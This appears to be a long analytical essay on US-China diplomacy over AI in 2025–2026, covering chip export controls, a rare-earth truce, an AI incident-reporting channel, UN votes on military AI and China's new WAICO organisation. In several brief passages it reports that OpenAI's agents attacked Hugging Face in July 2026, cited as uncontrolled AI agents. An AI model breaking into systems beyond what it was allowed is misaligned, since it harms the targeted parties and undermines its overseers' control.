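| Exchange of testing practice, which Bessent expected in November 2026 | Exchange of testing practice, if it happens | It would reveal what American tests miss | The same, but less where its models are already public | None | Bessent announced it; China has not confirmed it |
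| Shenzhen, November 2026: people take part in major military decisions | Shared principle, which only the American side has reported | Little, as long as nobody defines "major" | The same | None | Unclear; Xi had called for human control of AI in general |

### What the two sides traded instead

The biggest exchange over technology in these years concerned minerals. In October 2025 China announced broad new controls on rare earth exports. Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of that month and agreed on a truce. The White House said in its *Fact Sheet* (2025) that China would "effectively eliminate" its existing and proposed controls on critical minerals. China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit* calls China's concession a suspension, tied to a one-year truce. The difference matters because a government can end a suspension whenever it likes. In exchange, the United States suspended for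 a year a new rule that had extended its export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by blacklisted firms.

China, the follower in AI, used its chokepoint to get the United States, the leader, to relax a technology control. China offered no safety commitment in return.

In September 2026 the two sides extended the truce, including the pause on mineral controls, by two months to about 10 January 2027. China kept some of its leverage. According to an Associated Press report in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the White House was still working to get rare-earth shipments back to "appropriate levels" almost a year after the original deal. The short extension also suits China because it brings the United States back to negotiations soon, and China can restrict mineral exports again.

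In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the American government taking a quarter of the revenue. This was a concession by the definition used here, since Washington had previously kept such chips out of China. But Nvidia and the Treasury also stood to profit, and Nvidia's best chips remained banned. The decision came five months before the two presidents agreed to talk about AI, so it can't have been made in exchange for anything said in those talks.

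Access to the H200 may not have been worth much to China either. Bessent said in November that there had been a "paucity of orders" for the chip because China was trying to build its own chip industry, though he thought it was many years behind. He has an interest in playing down the sales, but low orders fit China's wider policy of replacing American technology. Beijing seems to have preferred slower progress with its own chips to the risk of depending on a supplier that can stop selling.

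On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American Commerce Department tightened its chip rules again, but the meeting still went ahead. The new measures cover chips in data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Renting had become a way round controls on chip exports, because a developer in Beijing can send its code and data to such a centre over the internet, train a model there, and receive the finished parameters without any chip entering China.

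The harm to China depends on what share of their training Chinese developers did on rented chips and how fast they can replace that capacity at home. The companies renting out the chips, many of them in third countries, also lose customers. A drawback for the United States that has received little attention is that it can no longer learn about this training from cloud providers if Chinese developers move it to data centres in China. A future agreement on limits would need that information.

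After Chinese AI companies were accused of copying American models by distillation, Beijing called the accusations groundless and threatened to retaliate if Washington moved against the companies. Xi still received Trump in Shenzhen as planned, three days after the new rule, which showed that he would not make talks on AI conditional on access to chips. Either he valued the truce and the summit more than the rented compute, or he expected to gain nothing by refusing to talk.

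### Whether the leader gave up anything costly

On AI safety, the United States has given up almost nothing so far. It has not promised to stop or delay training any model, or to let anyone inspect one. Under the incident channel, it decides what to report. In August, before the channel existed, OpenAI published a technical report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face, so alerting Beijing to that kind of incident would mostly have meant sharing a few weeks early what the public learned anyway. Incidents in military or intelligence systems would be much more painful to disclose, and a government is most likely to keep quiet about those.

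The military understanding looks like a small concession for the same reason. On 30 September, seven weeks before Shenzhen, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. No report suggests that the understanding changed these plans. Two bills by Senator Mark Kelly to protect human judgment in military decisions have not passed, so American law doesn't yet include what Bessent said the two presidents agreed on.

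It is reasonable to hope that the easy commitments in the September agreement will lead to harder ones, as happened in the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union installed a hotline in 1963, agreed in 1971 to report nuclear accidents and limited their missiles in 1972. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the working-level and military contacts suggested an effort to make the relationship's stability last longer. But the Cold War sequence took nine years, which is longer than ChatGPT has existed and many times the American lead over China in AI.

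The record so far fits several theories, so it can't show which one is right. Waltz would expect two rivals to give up no capability that affects their relative position. In the simple bargain between a leader and a follower, a leader that puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent concedes less than 1 percent of the total value. Fearon expects only vague commitments when states don't believe they can enforce anything better. Telling these explanations apart would require evidence that the United States had turned down a serious offer from China, and neither government has reported such a refusal.

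MacCarthy and Schonander think the dialogue should remain a modest exchange of technical practice that excludes export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer confirmed in September that export controls were not on the agenda in the AI talks. Excluding them protects the talks from the dispute that soured the Geneva talks. But chips are also the most valuable thing the United States can offer China in exchange for a limit, so talks without them will probably produce only commitments that each side would make without getting anything in return.

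### Whether China asked for rules because it was behind

The United States proposed the September channel, so the channel doesn't fit the explanation that a follower wants safety rules to hold the leader back. On 28 September, a foreign reporter suggested to Guo Jiakun that the new mechanism seemed to reflect American thinking, according to etnet's *《中美關係》中國外交部：願同美方通過人工智能政府間對話等渠道保持溝通*. The reporter said China had favoured a comprehensive approach with ethical rules and many countries, while the Americans had favoured a narrow one with warnings between particular states. Guo did not dispute this. He replied that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, and that it was also willing to talk to the United States.

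China, the follower, therefore gave way on the form of the talks. The concession was small, because a bilateral channel doesn't stop China from promoting the UN or building its own AI organisation. In return, it got a regular one-on-one meeting with Washington. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" at the same press conference.

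Some of Beijing's requests concerned its position as the follower in AI. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. Washington had the export controls, so this was probably a request to loosen them. *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), published after the May summit by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, judged that Beijing was mainly trying to extend the trade truce and prevent new tariffs and export controls. China would ask for these things if it wanted to catch up, but it would be asking for chips rather than safety rules.

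Chinese leaders have nevertheless called for safety in general terms. Xi wants AI "always under human control", and Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that Xi and Trump had agreed to prevent its misuse and abuse, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Xiao sees the heads of American and Chinese AI companies beginning to agree on how important safety is. These statements may be sincere, but they are poor evidence that China's weakness produced them, because they don't propose any limit that would bind the United States more than China.

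The United States, though it leads in AI, was the one that asked for warnings and transparency, and it already knows more about China's published models than China knows about America's best ones. One explanation is that the United States worries about what Chinese models do when other people use them. Another is that it expects its more advanced systems to have the strangest accidents, and wants a way to explain them before a rival mistakes one for an attack. Bessent's statement that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" supports the second explanation.

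### Accidents, elections and the September channel

In May, Trump and Xi agreed to talk about AI. OpenAI's agents didn't attack Hugging Face until July, so the attack can't explain why the two governments began to talk. It could explain why an incident channel, which first appeared in September, became the main result. Bessent's list of subjects for the dialogue included AI agents that nobody can control, which describes the July attack well. Xiao, writing just before the summit, also gave the growing number of accidents as a reason to hold talks.

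A narrowing American lead is a rival explanation. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in the same month as the attack, and the lead looked smaller than it had in May. Berkowitz read the September pact as an American admission that China was a serious competitor. Because the attack and the release both came in July, their timing can't show which mattered more.

The content of the agreement gives a better clue. A government that fears its rival is catching up will want to slow the rival down, and a chip rule does that while a channel for reporting accidents doesn't. The United States did respond to Chinese competition, first by complaining about distillation and then with its rule on overseas data centres. The channel looks more like a response to accidents, though this is an inference from what the measures are useful for, and no American document has yet confirmed it.

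Both leaders probably wanted the summit to succeed for domestic political reasons. Trump faced congressional elections in November with energy prices high, and he used the meeting to ask Xi for more refined petroleum. China's economy was weak, and Beijing wanted the truce extended. Both leaders needed results to announce, and they could agree to an AI channel without giving up much. The channel is seventh of eight items on the Chinese list of results.

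But this doesn't explain why the leaders made AI one of their results when there were other easy things to agree on. Trump had little political interest in new rules for AI. Before the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). It was Bessent who pressed for the channel, making it a focus of his talks the weekend before. With another negotiator, or without the July attack, the September list might well have included a dialogue but no channel. The November chip rule has a domestic side too, since it came during a controversy over Nvidia's dealings with China and after Bessent had voiced disagreements with the commerce secretary over chip policy.

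Relative power best explains what the agreements leave out. Neither government has offered to stop developing AI at any level of capability, and both have said so openly.

### Two refusals to slow down

Trump rejects what he calls "globalist regulation" of AI. After Shenzhen he said he could accept reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". Bessent added a security argument, saying that Chinese models were behind any AI-based attack people see and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

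This argument is partly right, because a better model can find and repair weaknesses before a worse one exploits them. But Bessent is wrong about the attackers, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were OpenAI's. An objection to global regulation also doesn't apply to a limit agreed between two countries, such as the one in the INF Treaty. And if the United States is leading "by a lot", as Trump says, it has more room to delay than a country with a slim lead. His position is consistent only if he thinks the danger is small or that no Chinese promise to slow down could be trusted, and he has not made a case for either.

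Beijing's refusal is no better argued. Its Foreign Ministry dismissed the American technology leaders' calls to pace development as "fear-mongering", which implies that there is not much to fear and is hard to reconcile with Xi's own insistence on human control. China does have a legitimate objection to Amodei's version of the plan, which would combine an American slowdown with tighter chip restrictions and keep China behind. But if Beijing objected only to those terms, it could propose a slowdown that bound both countries equally. Instead, it points to the United Nations, where rules would take years to negotiate and Chinese developers could carry on in the meantime.

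China's rejection of an American slowdown seems odd, since a slowdown would give China time to catch up. Chinese officials may expect that their own companies would have to slow down next. They may also know how much those companies learn from new American models. Or they may be hiding their concern to avoid making concessions to get a deal, and American officials may be doing the same.

Trump wrote in September that he wanted to leave AI where it was and that this was "China's position also". Xi's remarks at the White House were more cautious, but Trump had described Beijing's policy correctly on the narrower question of whether to slow down.

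## How the strongest states' signatures change multilateral texts

Most AI safety texts since 2023 have come from meetings of dozens of states. A host that wants both the United States and China to sign has to write terms both will accept, which may require very little of them. If the host writes stricter terms, the states that build the most capable systems may refuse to sign, and the text will then apply mainly to countries with little AI development to restrain.

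Countries other than the United States and China have about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, by a rough 2025 count. If danger were proportional to computing power, a strict agreement that all of these countries kept would address only a tenth of the danger. A weak agreement could do as much by getting every country, including the United States and China, to reduce the danger it poses by a tenth. Both estimates are generous, because developers could move to countries outside the strict agreement, and the weak one may change nothing.

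The political scientist Arild Underdal's 1980 "law of the least ambitious program" holds that when every important party must agree, the result can go no further than the least enthusiastic of them will accept. Michael Gilligan argued in a 2004 article that an agreement with many members can still be demanding if they may take on different duties, because a reluctant state then doesn't lower the standard for the rest. That works when the reluctant states matter little to the problem, but in AI the duties of the United States and China matter most.

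### Drezner's four kinds of standard

Daniel Drezner argues in *All Politics Is Global* (2007) that international regulation is effective only when the great powers agree on it. He defines great powers by the size of their internal markets and identifies two, the United States and the European Union. Other states adjust to the powers' rules because they want to sell in those markets. International organisations can't make up for disagreement between the powers.

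| | Great powers want similar rules | Great powers want different rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Other states want much the same** | Harmonised standards, which nearly everyone adopts and keeps | Rival standards, with each power recruiting followers for its own |
| **Other states want something else** | Club standards, which the powers settle in a small group and press on the rest | Sham standards, with little or no monitoring or enforcement |

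Genetically modified food is one of his examples of rival standards, because the American and European governments promoted incompatible rules. Governments accept sham standards because they can tell voters that global rules exist while changing little themselves.

For rules on the most capable models, China has to replace the European Union as the second power alongside the United States, since few of those models are European. On that reading, AI belongs with the sham standards. CNews (2026), a Russian technology site, reported that at the UN Security Council in September 2026 the American representative rejected global governance of AI, while the Chinese side called for restrictions and close cooperation. Many poorer countries mainly want access to the technology.

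But agreement between the powers hasn't produced strong rules either. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The Morning Star reported that 123 countries, including China, co-sponsored it. A few months later the Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution with American support, according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support to Equalize Global AI*. Both resolutions covered only civilian uses, and neither included a way to check what states did. Drezner could reply, probably correctly, that the powers agreed only on wording, but that reply makes his theory hard to disprove unless we know what each government wanted before it signed.

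### What the texts ask, and who supports them

The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records the December 2025 votes, and the UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* records a 2024 committee vote. Numbers joined by dashes are the votes for, against and abstaining, in that order.

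| Text | United States | China | Support | Strongest safety duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | 28 countries and the EU | Developers of the most capable models have a strong responsibility to test them |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Signed | Attended, did not sign | 27 countries and the EU | States intend to identify thresholds of severe risk |
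| Paris statement, February 2025 | Refused | Signed | About 60 countries and organisations | AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | 88 countries and organisations | Recognises the importance of secure and trustworthy AI; initiatives are voluntary |
| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | About 60 countries | People remain responsible for military decisions that involve AI |
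| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | About 60 countries | People keep control of actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | 35 countries | People answer for AI-driven weapons, under clear command structures |
| UN, autonomous weapons, December 2023 | For | Abstained | 152–4–11 | Asks the Secretary-General for a report |
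| UN, autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Against | Abstained | 164–6–7 | States should work towards completing the elements of an instrument |
| UN, autonomous weapons, October 2026 | Against | Not among the opponents | 163 for, 5 against | Calls for negotiations on rules |
| Conventional weapons conference, November 2026 | Accepted a weakened text | Did not block it | Consensus of 128 states | Work towards an accord by 2028, perhaps not binding |
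| UN, military AI, November 2024 (committee) | For | Neither opposed nor abstained | 165–2–6 | Encourages states to address the risks |
| UN, military AI, December 2025 | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained | 167–5–5 | Convenes informal talks |
| UN, AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | Against | Apparently abstained | 118–9–44 | Demands human control and oversight |
| UN, scientific panel and Global Dialogue, August 2025 | Did not force a vote | Did not force a vote | Adopted without a vote | None; creates the two bodies |
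| UN, members of the scientific panel, February 2026 | Against | For | 117–2–2 | None; appoints 40 experts |
| UN, Russian draft on AI governance, November 2026 (committee) | Objected | For | 79 for, 57 against | States should protect human rights throughout an AI system's life |

### Whether American reluctance weakened the language

The summit declarations became weaker on safety, but American reluctance explains only part of the change. At Bletchley, the United States and China both signed a warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The Seoul ministerial statement, which the United States signed and China did not, was the most demanding of the four summit texts. Its signatories said they intended to identify the point at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and to prepare proposals before the next summit. At the same meeting, 16 companies, including the Chinese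 developer Zhipu (now Z.ai), promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below such thresholds.

The Paris statement contained no thresholds, but the United States still refused to sign it. In his speech there, Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation. Britain also declined, partly because it thought the text didn't deal properly with national security. France had widened the agenda to jobs, energy use and AI in the public interest, so it had probably pushed safety aside for its own priorities before the Americans refused.

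Both powers signed the declaration in New Delhi a year later. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. This did not contradict the declaration, which created no governance. But India wanted to talk about access and development, and might have written much the same text even if the American government had been more open to global governance.

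The resolutions on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, moved in the opposite direction. In 2023 the United States voted for a resolution whose main practical result was a report. By 2025 the text pointed towards "future negotiations", and the United States voted against it. The resolution of October 2026 called for negotiations outright. Only the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea opposed it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

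The difference comes largely from the voting rules. A General Assembly resolution needs only a majority, so its sponsors can make the text stricter and still pass it if they lose one powerful state's vote. A summit host has more reason to please the leading states, because a declaration on advanced AI looks like a failure without their signatures.

Where any state can block a decision, the most reluctant states have even more influence. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers, works by consensus. Its 128 members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. Nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed one, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The members agreed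 to work towards an accord by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the "watered-down agreement" to large arms producers.

A month earlier, a similar majority had passed a call for negotiations in the General Assembly. The comparison shows how much a veto matters, but not how much American power added to its effect, because Russia alone could have blocked a binding mandate.

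### When military freedom is at stake

The United States and China both endorsed the first REAIM text in 2023. The United States then supported the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons and the 2024 REAIM text, while China abstained on the resolution and did not endorse the REAIM text. Both have withheld support from the main texts that point towards military limits only since late 2025. The United States changed its position after Donald Trump returned to office, and its lead over China had not suddenly grown, so the change of government explains the shift better than a change in relative power does.

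When the United States refuses to support a resolution, it votes against it, while China usually abstains. An abstention lets China keep its military options without openly opposing the developing countries that support most of these resolutions. China neither voted against nor abstained on the 2025 resolution on military AI, which only arranged talks. It seems willing to discuss the subject but reluctant to support texts that could lead to rules.

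The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States voted against even the talks, although it had supported the previous year's resolution. The United States also opposed the scientific panel, which has no military mandate. According to AP (2026), the American representative called the panel "a significant overreach" and said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. Keeping military freedom is a reasonable explanation of China's votes, but the United States is also defending a general position that the UN should not govern AI.

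The American position may affect whether other governments sign. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the REAIM text of 2024. At A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, the United States declined to sign a non-binding set of principles, and only 35 of more than 80 participants endorsed it, according to Gamereactor's *USA og Kina nekter å undertegne internasjonal erklæring om militær kunstig intelligens*, which relays a Reuters report. Officials described a dilemma in which a state that restrains itself may fall behind rivals that don't. Poor relations between Washington and its European allies also made governments hesitate. Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine signed without the United States. The 2024 and 2026 texts also differed, so the American position may not explain the whole drop in endorsements.

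### What a majority can do without the leader

General Assembly resolutions are recommendations to governments, but the Assembly can decide which bodies to create and which meetings to hold. It has used this power despite American opposition. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the Assembly decided in August 2025 to create the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. The United States spoke strongly against the UN's role the day before the Dialogue's formal launch that September, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. In February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against the panel's members, while American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. The panel started work and finished its first report in three months.

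The 2025 resolution on military AI also led to a three-day exchange in Geneva in June, which Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes as the first UN gathering on the subject. The United States voted against the resolution, but its vote could not prevent the meeting.

The Global Dialogue met in the same city on 6 and 7 July. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) reports that governments, companies, academics and civil society discussed the widening technological gap between the AI superpowers and everyone else. The agenda also covered safe development and how to make national rules work together. According to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres said any future agreement must put safety first, especially children's safety. Participants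 asked to move from abstract ethics to concrete implementation, but the meeting's closing call for an inclusive and collaborative system of governance was still rather abstract.

UN officials acknowledged these limits. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, called agreement among 193 member states "almost impossible", as Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, reported from a summit held in Geneva the same week. Tomas Lamanauskas of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, thought binding global frameworks were essentially out of reach in the current political climate. The ITU also launched a commission of more than 40 members to widen access to AI, though it has no power to make rules. Executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft joined, but the American and Chinese governments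 did not.

Stokel-Walker thinks technical standards may now matter more than formal agreements. In March 2025 the ITU adopted a standard for testing large AI models, and a state-backed Chinese academy is leading the work to turn it into a testing system. Whoever writes a test can influence what buyers and regulators consider safe. But ITU standards are voluntary, and American developers can ignore this one unless customers or governments insist on it. It could become what Drezner calls a rival standard if enough large markets adopt it.

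A majority can also write its own treaty. Supporters of a ban on landmines left consensus-bound talks in Geneva and concluded a treaty in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China. The United States stayed out but hardly used such mines for decades. In 2024, however, it supplied them to Ukraine, and the next year Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because they feared Russia. Landmines had never been central to American power, and a majority would find it much harder to stigmatise AI systems that the United States considers essential to its economy and army.

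The majorities are less solid than they look. In November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee approved a Russian draft on non-military AI with only 79 votes in favour and 57 against. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) reported 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN, reported 47, and objections from the United States and the European Union. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored the draft, and the Russian news site Nakanune listed China, India and Brazil among its supporters. Sputnik, which is Russian state media, highlighted the draft's opposition to an AI monopoly of a few countries and corporations. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

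European governments voted with China for the scientific panel in February, but nine months later the European Union objected to a draft that China supported. States that change partners depending on the subject and sponsor look more like ordinary bargainers than a coalition against American power. None of them had to give up anything valuable to cast these votes.

Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, write that international efforts on AI and security grew in "breadth and depth" in 2025. The growth in breadth is obvious from the number of forums, but the growth in depth is more doubtful, at least if depth means what a state must do differently. Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, had already called for moving from symbolic gestures to enforceable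 commitments. Such commitments would be an improvement if the leading states accepted them, but the votes since then suggest that those states would be the first to refuse.

### Whether shared wording is shared commitment

A two-year Cambridge University project, described in *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026), found far more agreement than these votes suggest. It analysed 1,041 policy documents, spanning a decade, from nine international bodies, including the UN, NATO, the African Union and ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. The project found that these bodies share priorities such as accountability for algorithms, data protection, retraining of workers, security cooperation, and the use of AI in health and climate policy, although the prevailing view was that rivalry between the United States and China would have pushed them apart.

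The bodies pursue these priorities by different means. For transparency, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC relies on officials who authorise AI-assisted decisions, while ASEAN wants citizens to know when AI affects a decision about them. The African Union wants explanations that make sense in local terms, and the G20 group of large economies relies on common principles. Turbov calls these methods functionally equivalent because they all let people examine and challenge an AI system's decisions. He concludes that governments can cooperate without adopting identical rules, and that such agreement should survive political quarrels because governments didn't have to negotiate it.

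Turbov's practical advice is sensible, but the evidence that the bodies agreed independently is thin. Turbov names only eight of the nine bodies and doesn't explain how the project decided that two documents shared a priority. The bodies also share many members. The United States belongs to at least six of the eight, so similar wording may come from the same governments repeating themselves. In one of Turbov's examples, the G20 endorsed AI principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had adopted in 2019. This is a case of one organisation borrowing from another, though it supports the idea that voluntary wording can spread and become the starting point for later rules.

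A larger problem is that documents show what governments write about rather than what they do. We can't learn from them, for example, whether anyone has successfully challenged an AI decision in an ASEAN country. The shared priorities also mostly require the leading states to give up little. Turbov's list of them doesn't include a limit on the most capable models.

Nuclear command is a good test of shared wording because nearly everyone agrees that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The United States and China agreed on this in Lima, and India said the same to the General Assembly in October 2026, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Yet when Mexico proposed a resolution on the subject in 2025, the nuclear-armed states all voted against it or abstained, according to *First Committee Monitor,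 Vol. 23, No. 6*, from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows UN votes. China and India did not vote against it, so they must have abstained.

The resolution covers more than the Lima promise. Its text, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), demands human control and oversight of the whole command, control and communications system. Under the Lima text, a military could let AI analyse signals and recommend a response, as long as a person made the final decision. The resolution would also require oversight of the software that shaped the recommendation. It also refers to the "total elimination of nuclear weapons", language that nuclear states seldom welcome from states without them. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from an Indian research institute, lists the divide between these two groups among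 the resolution's main limits.

The American vote against the resolution is therefore no evidence that the United States wants machines to launch missiles. In December 2026, 75 states again called for human control of nuclear weapons at a conference on the treaty that bans them. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to the Indian news service ETV Bharat.

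## How China and others build a counterweight

A government that wants to depend less on American AI can build up its own industry, found an organisation that Washington doesn't control, or give technology away so that other countries need American suppliers less. China is doing all three. But these actions count as balancing only if China is taking them to offset American power, and it might be taking them to make money, gain prestige or help poorer countries.

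### Making chips at home

China was supporting its chip industry long before the current rivalry over AI, and it set up a national semiconductor fund in 2014. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) recounts that the United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019 and introduced broad controls on advanced chips in 2022. Brooks and Wohlforth count an action as balancing only if the state would not have taken it had the United States been weaker. China's early support for its chip industry looks like ordinary industrial policy by that test.

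China's response to Nvidia's H200 chip is better evidence of balancing. Bessent said that Chinese customers ordered few of the chips after Washington licensed them, yet Chinese developers wanted American computing power enough to rent it abroad. Beijing therefore probably discouraged the orders, which left its developers with less computing power than they could have had but let Chinese chipmakers keep customers they might have lost. Brooks and Wohlforth look for this kind of sacrifice, in which a state accepts a loss to escape dependence.

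But a government that only wanted to protect a young industry from foreign competition might also refuse American chips. To tell the two motives apart, one would have to see how Beijing treats suppliers that Washington can't control. If it shuts out their better products too, it is mainly protecting Chinese companies. If it buys from them freely, its refusal looks more like fear of being cut off.

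Nvidia said in its annual report that by the end of its 2026 fiscal year, in January, it was effectively shut out of the Chinese market for data-centre chips. According to InfoCom, Nvidia added that this had helped its competitors attract more customers and developers. Nvidia has an interest in saying this because it wants to sell to China, but the claim is plausible. Programmers write their software for a particular kind of chip, and once they have rewritten it for Huawei's, switching back takes time and money. If Washington then lifted its controls, many customers might not return.

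In Shanghai in July 2026, Huawei presented its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a system that links many chips to train large models. Linking more chips can partly make up for weaker ones if there is enough electricity, and China has plenty.

American leverage could disappear long before China catches up. In the simple bargain between a leader and a follower, a threat is worth half the difference in the harm it does to each side. In an invented example, cutting off chips harms China by 0.10 and the United States by 0.02 through lost sales, so the threat adds 0.04 to the American share. If China can make enough chips at home to reduce its harm to 0.04, the threat adds only 0.01. At 0.02 it adds nothing, even though Chinese chips are still worse. An offer of chips in exchange for a safety commitment is therefore probably worth more now than in a few years, but Washington has a reason not to make it early,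 because the chips would strengthen China in the next negotiation.

China's self-reliance would also make a cap on training compute harder to verify, because inspectors need to know how many chips each country has. Washington can demand Nvidia's sales records, but nobody outside China has comparable records for Huawei. Proposals to build verification devices into AI chips would likewise require Chinese manufacturers to install the devices and American inspectors to trust the result.

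Europe is also trying to build capacity, but has had less success in reducing its dependence. Elena Yurieva, an independent researcher, describes a European Union investment programme of €200 billion (*Who moves next in the global AI race?*). But she notes that non-European companies own much of the new infrastructure in Europe, such as the data-centre campus that Microsoft is helping to build in Portugal. An American company that runs a data centre in Portugal must still obey American export rules. European private equity and venture capital firms also invested almost as much in American AI companies in 2025 ($6.2 billion) as in European ones ($6.8 billion). The Union seems to be improving its outside option rather than opposing the United States, since Yurieva describes the programme as part of a search for sovereignty and the Union joined an American-led coalition on AI supply chains in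 June 2026.

### An organisation with its seat in Shanghai

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan. The plan's 13 points mostly concern the use of AI, infrastructure, data and cooperation. One point deals mainly with safety and calls for risk testing, sharing information about threats, and emergency response. No other state had to sign the plan, and it has no means of enforcement.

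Chinese state media presented WAICO as a political project from the start. *China's WAICO proposal and the reordering of global AI governance* (Xu, 2025), a commentary for the state broadcaster CGTN, called the proposal "a geopolitical signal". For almost a year, no other country publicly announced that it would join, according to *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Then 29 states, including China, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026.

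The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). That gives it a firmer legal basis than the AI summits, which produce declarations but no permanent body. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that any state may join, members can leave on a year's notice, and the organisation may deal only with civilian AI.

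A Council of all the members makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council tries to reach consensus, but if that fails, two thirds of the members present and voting can decide, so on paper China has no veto. Two thirds of all members must attend, which means 26 of the current 38. If all 26 voted, 18 of them could outvote China.

The rules could work very differently at the beginning, because the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. With three members, two would be enough to hold a meeting and make decisions. Magliveras worries that this would turn WAICO into a bilateral arrangement. The first members could also settle the rules of procedure and the scale of contributions before most other members had a vote.

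China approved the agreement first, in November, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Russia's government then accepted it by decree. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* reports that both the decree and the agreement take effect on 26 November. But public reports name only these two approvals, so the date may apply only to Russia's decree.

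WAICO members pay annual contributions on a scale modelled on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which has a special class for the least developed countries. WAICO may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if its Council agrees and the money doesn't distort WAICO's aims, and it may earn revenue from joint projects. Poor countries can therefore probably join cheaply. China and its companies could pay for much of the work, which might give them more influence than they have under the voting rules.

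Eight more states joined soon after the ceremony, and a ninth had signed by November. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists the first 37, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Kenya and Vietnam. India, Japan, South Korea and all members of the European Union are absent from the list. So is Thailand, although its prime minister attended the July conference. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 have nearly half of the world's territory and population. Apart from China, none of them builds models close to the best.

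One of the agreement's four purposes is for members to address the risks of AI collectively and promote AI that is safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy. WAICO's functions, however, are mostly about development. It will match suppliers of AI with buyers among its members, help countries build skills, encourage open-source software and coordinate national strategies, governance rules and technical standards. SESEC lists WAICO's three work priorities as capacity building, matching supply and demand, and supporting the UN.

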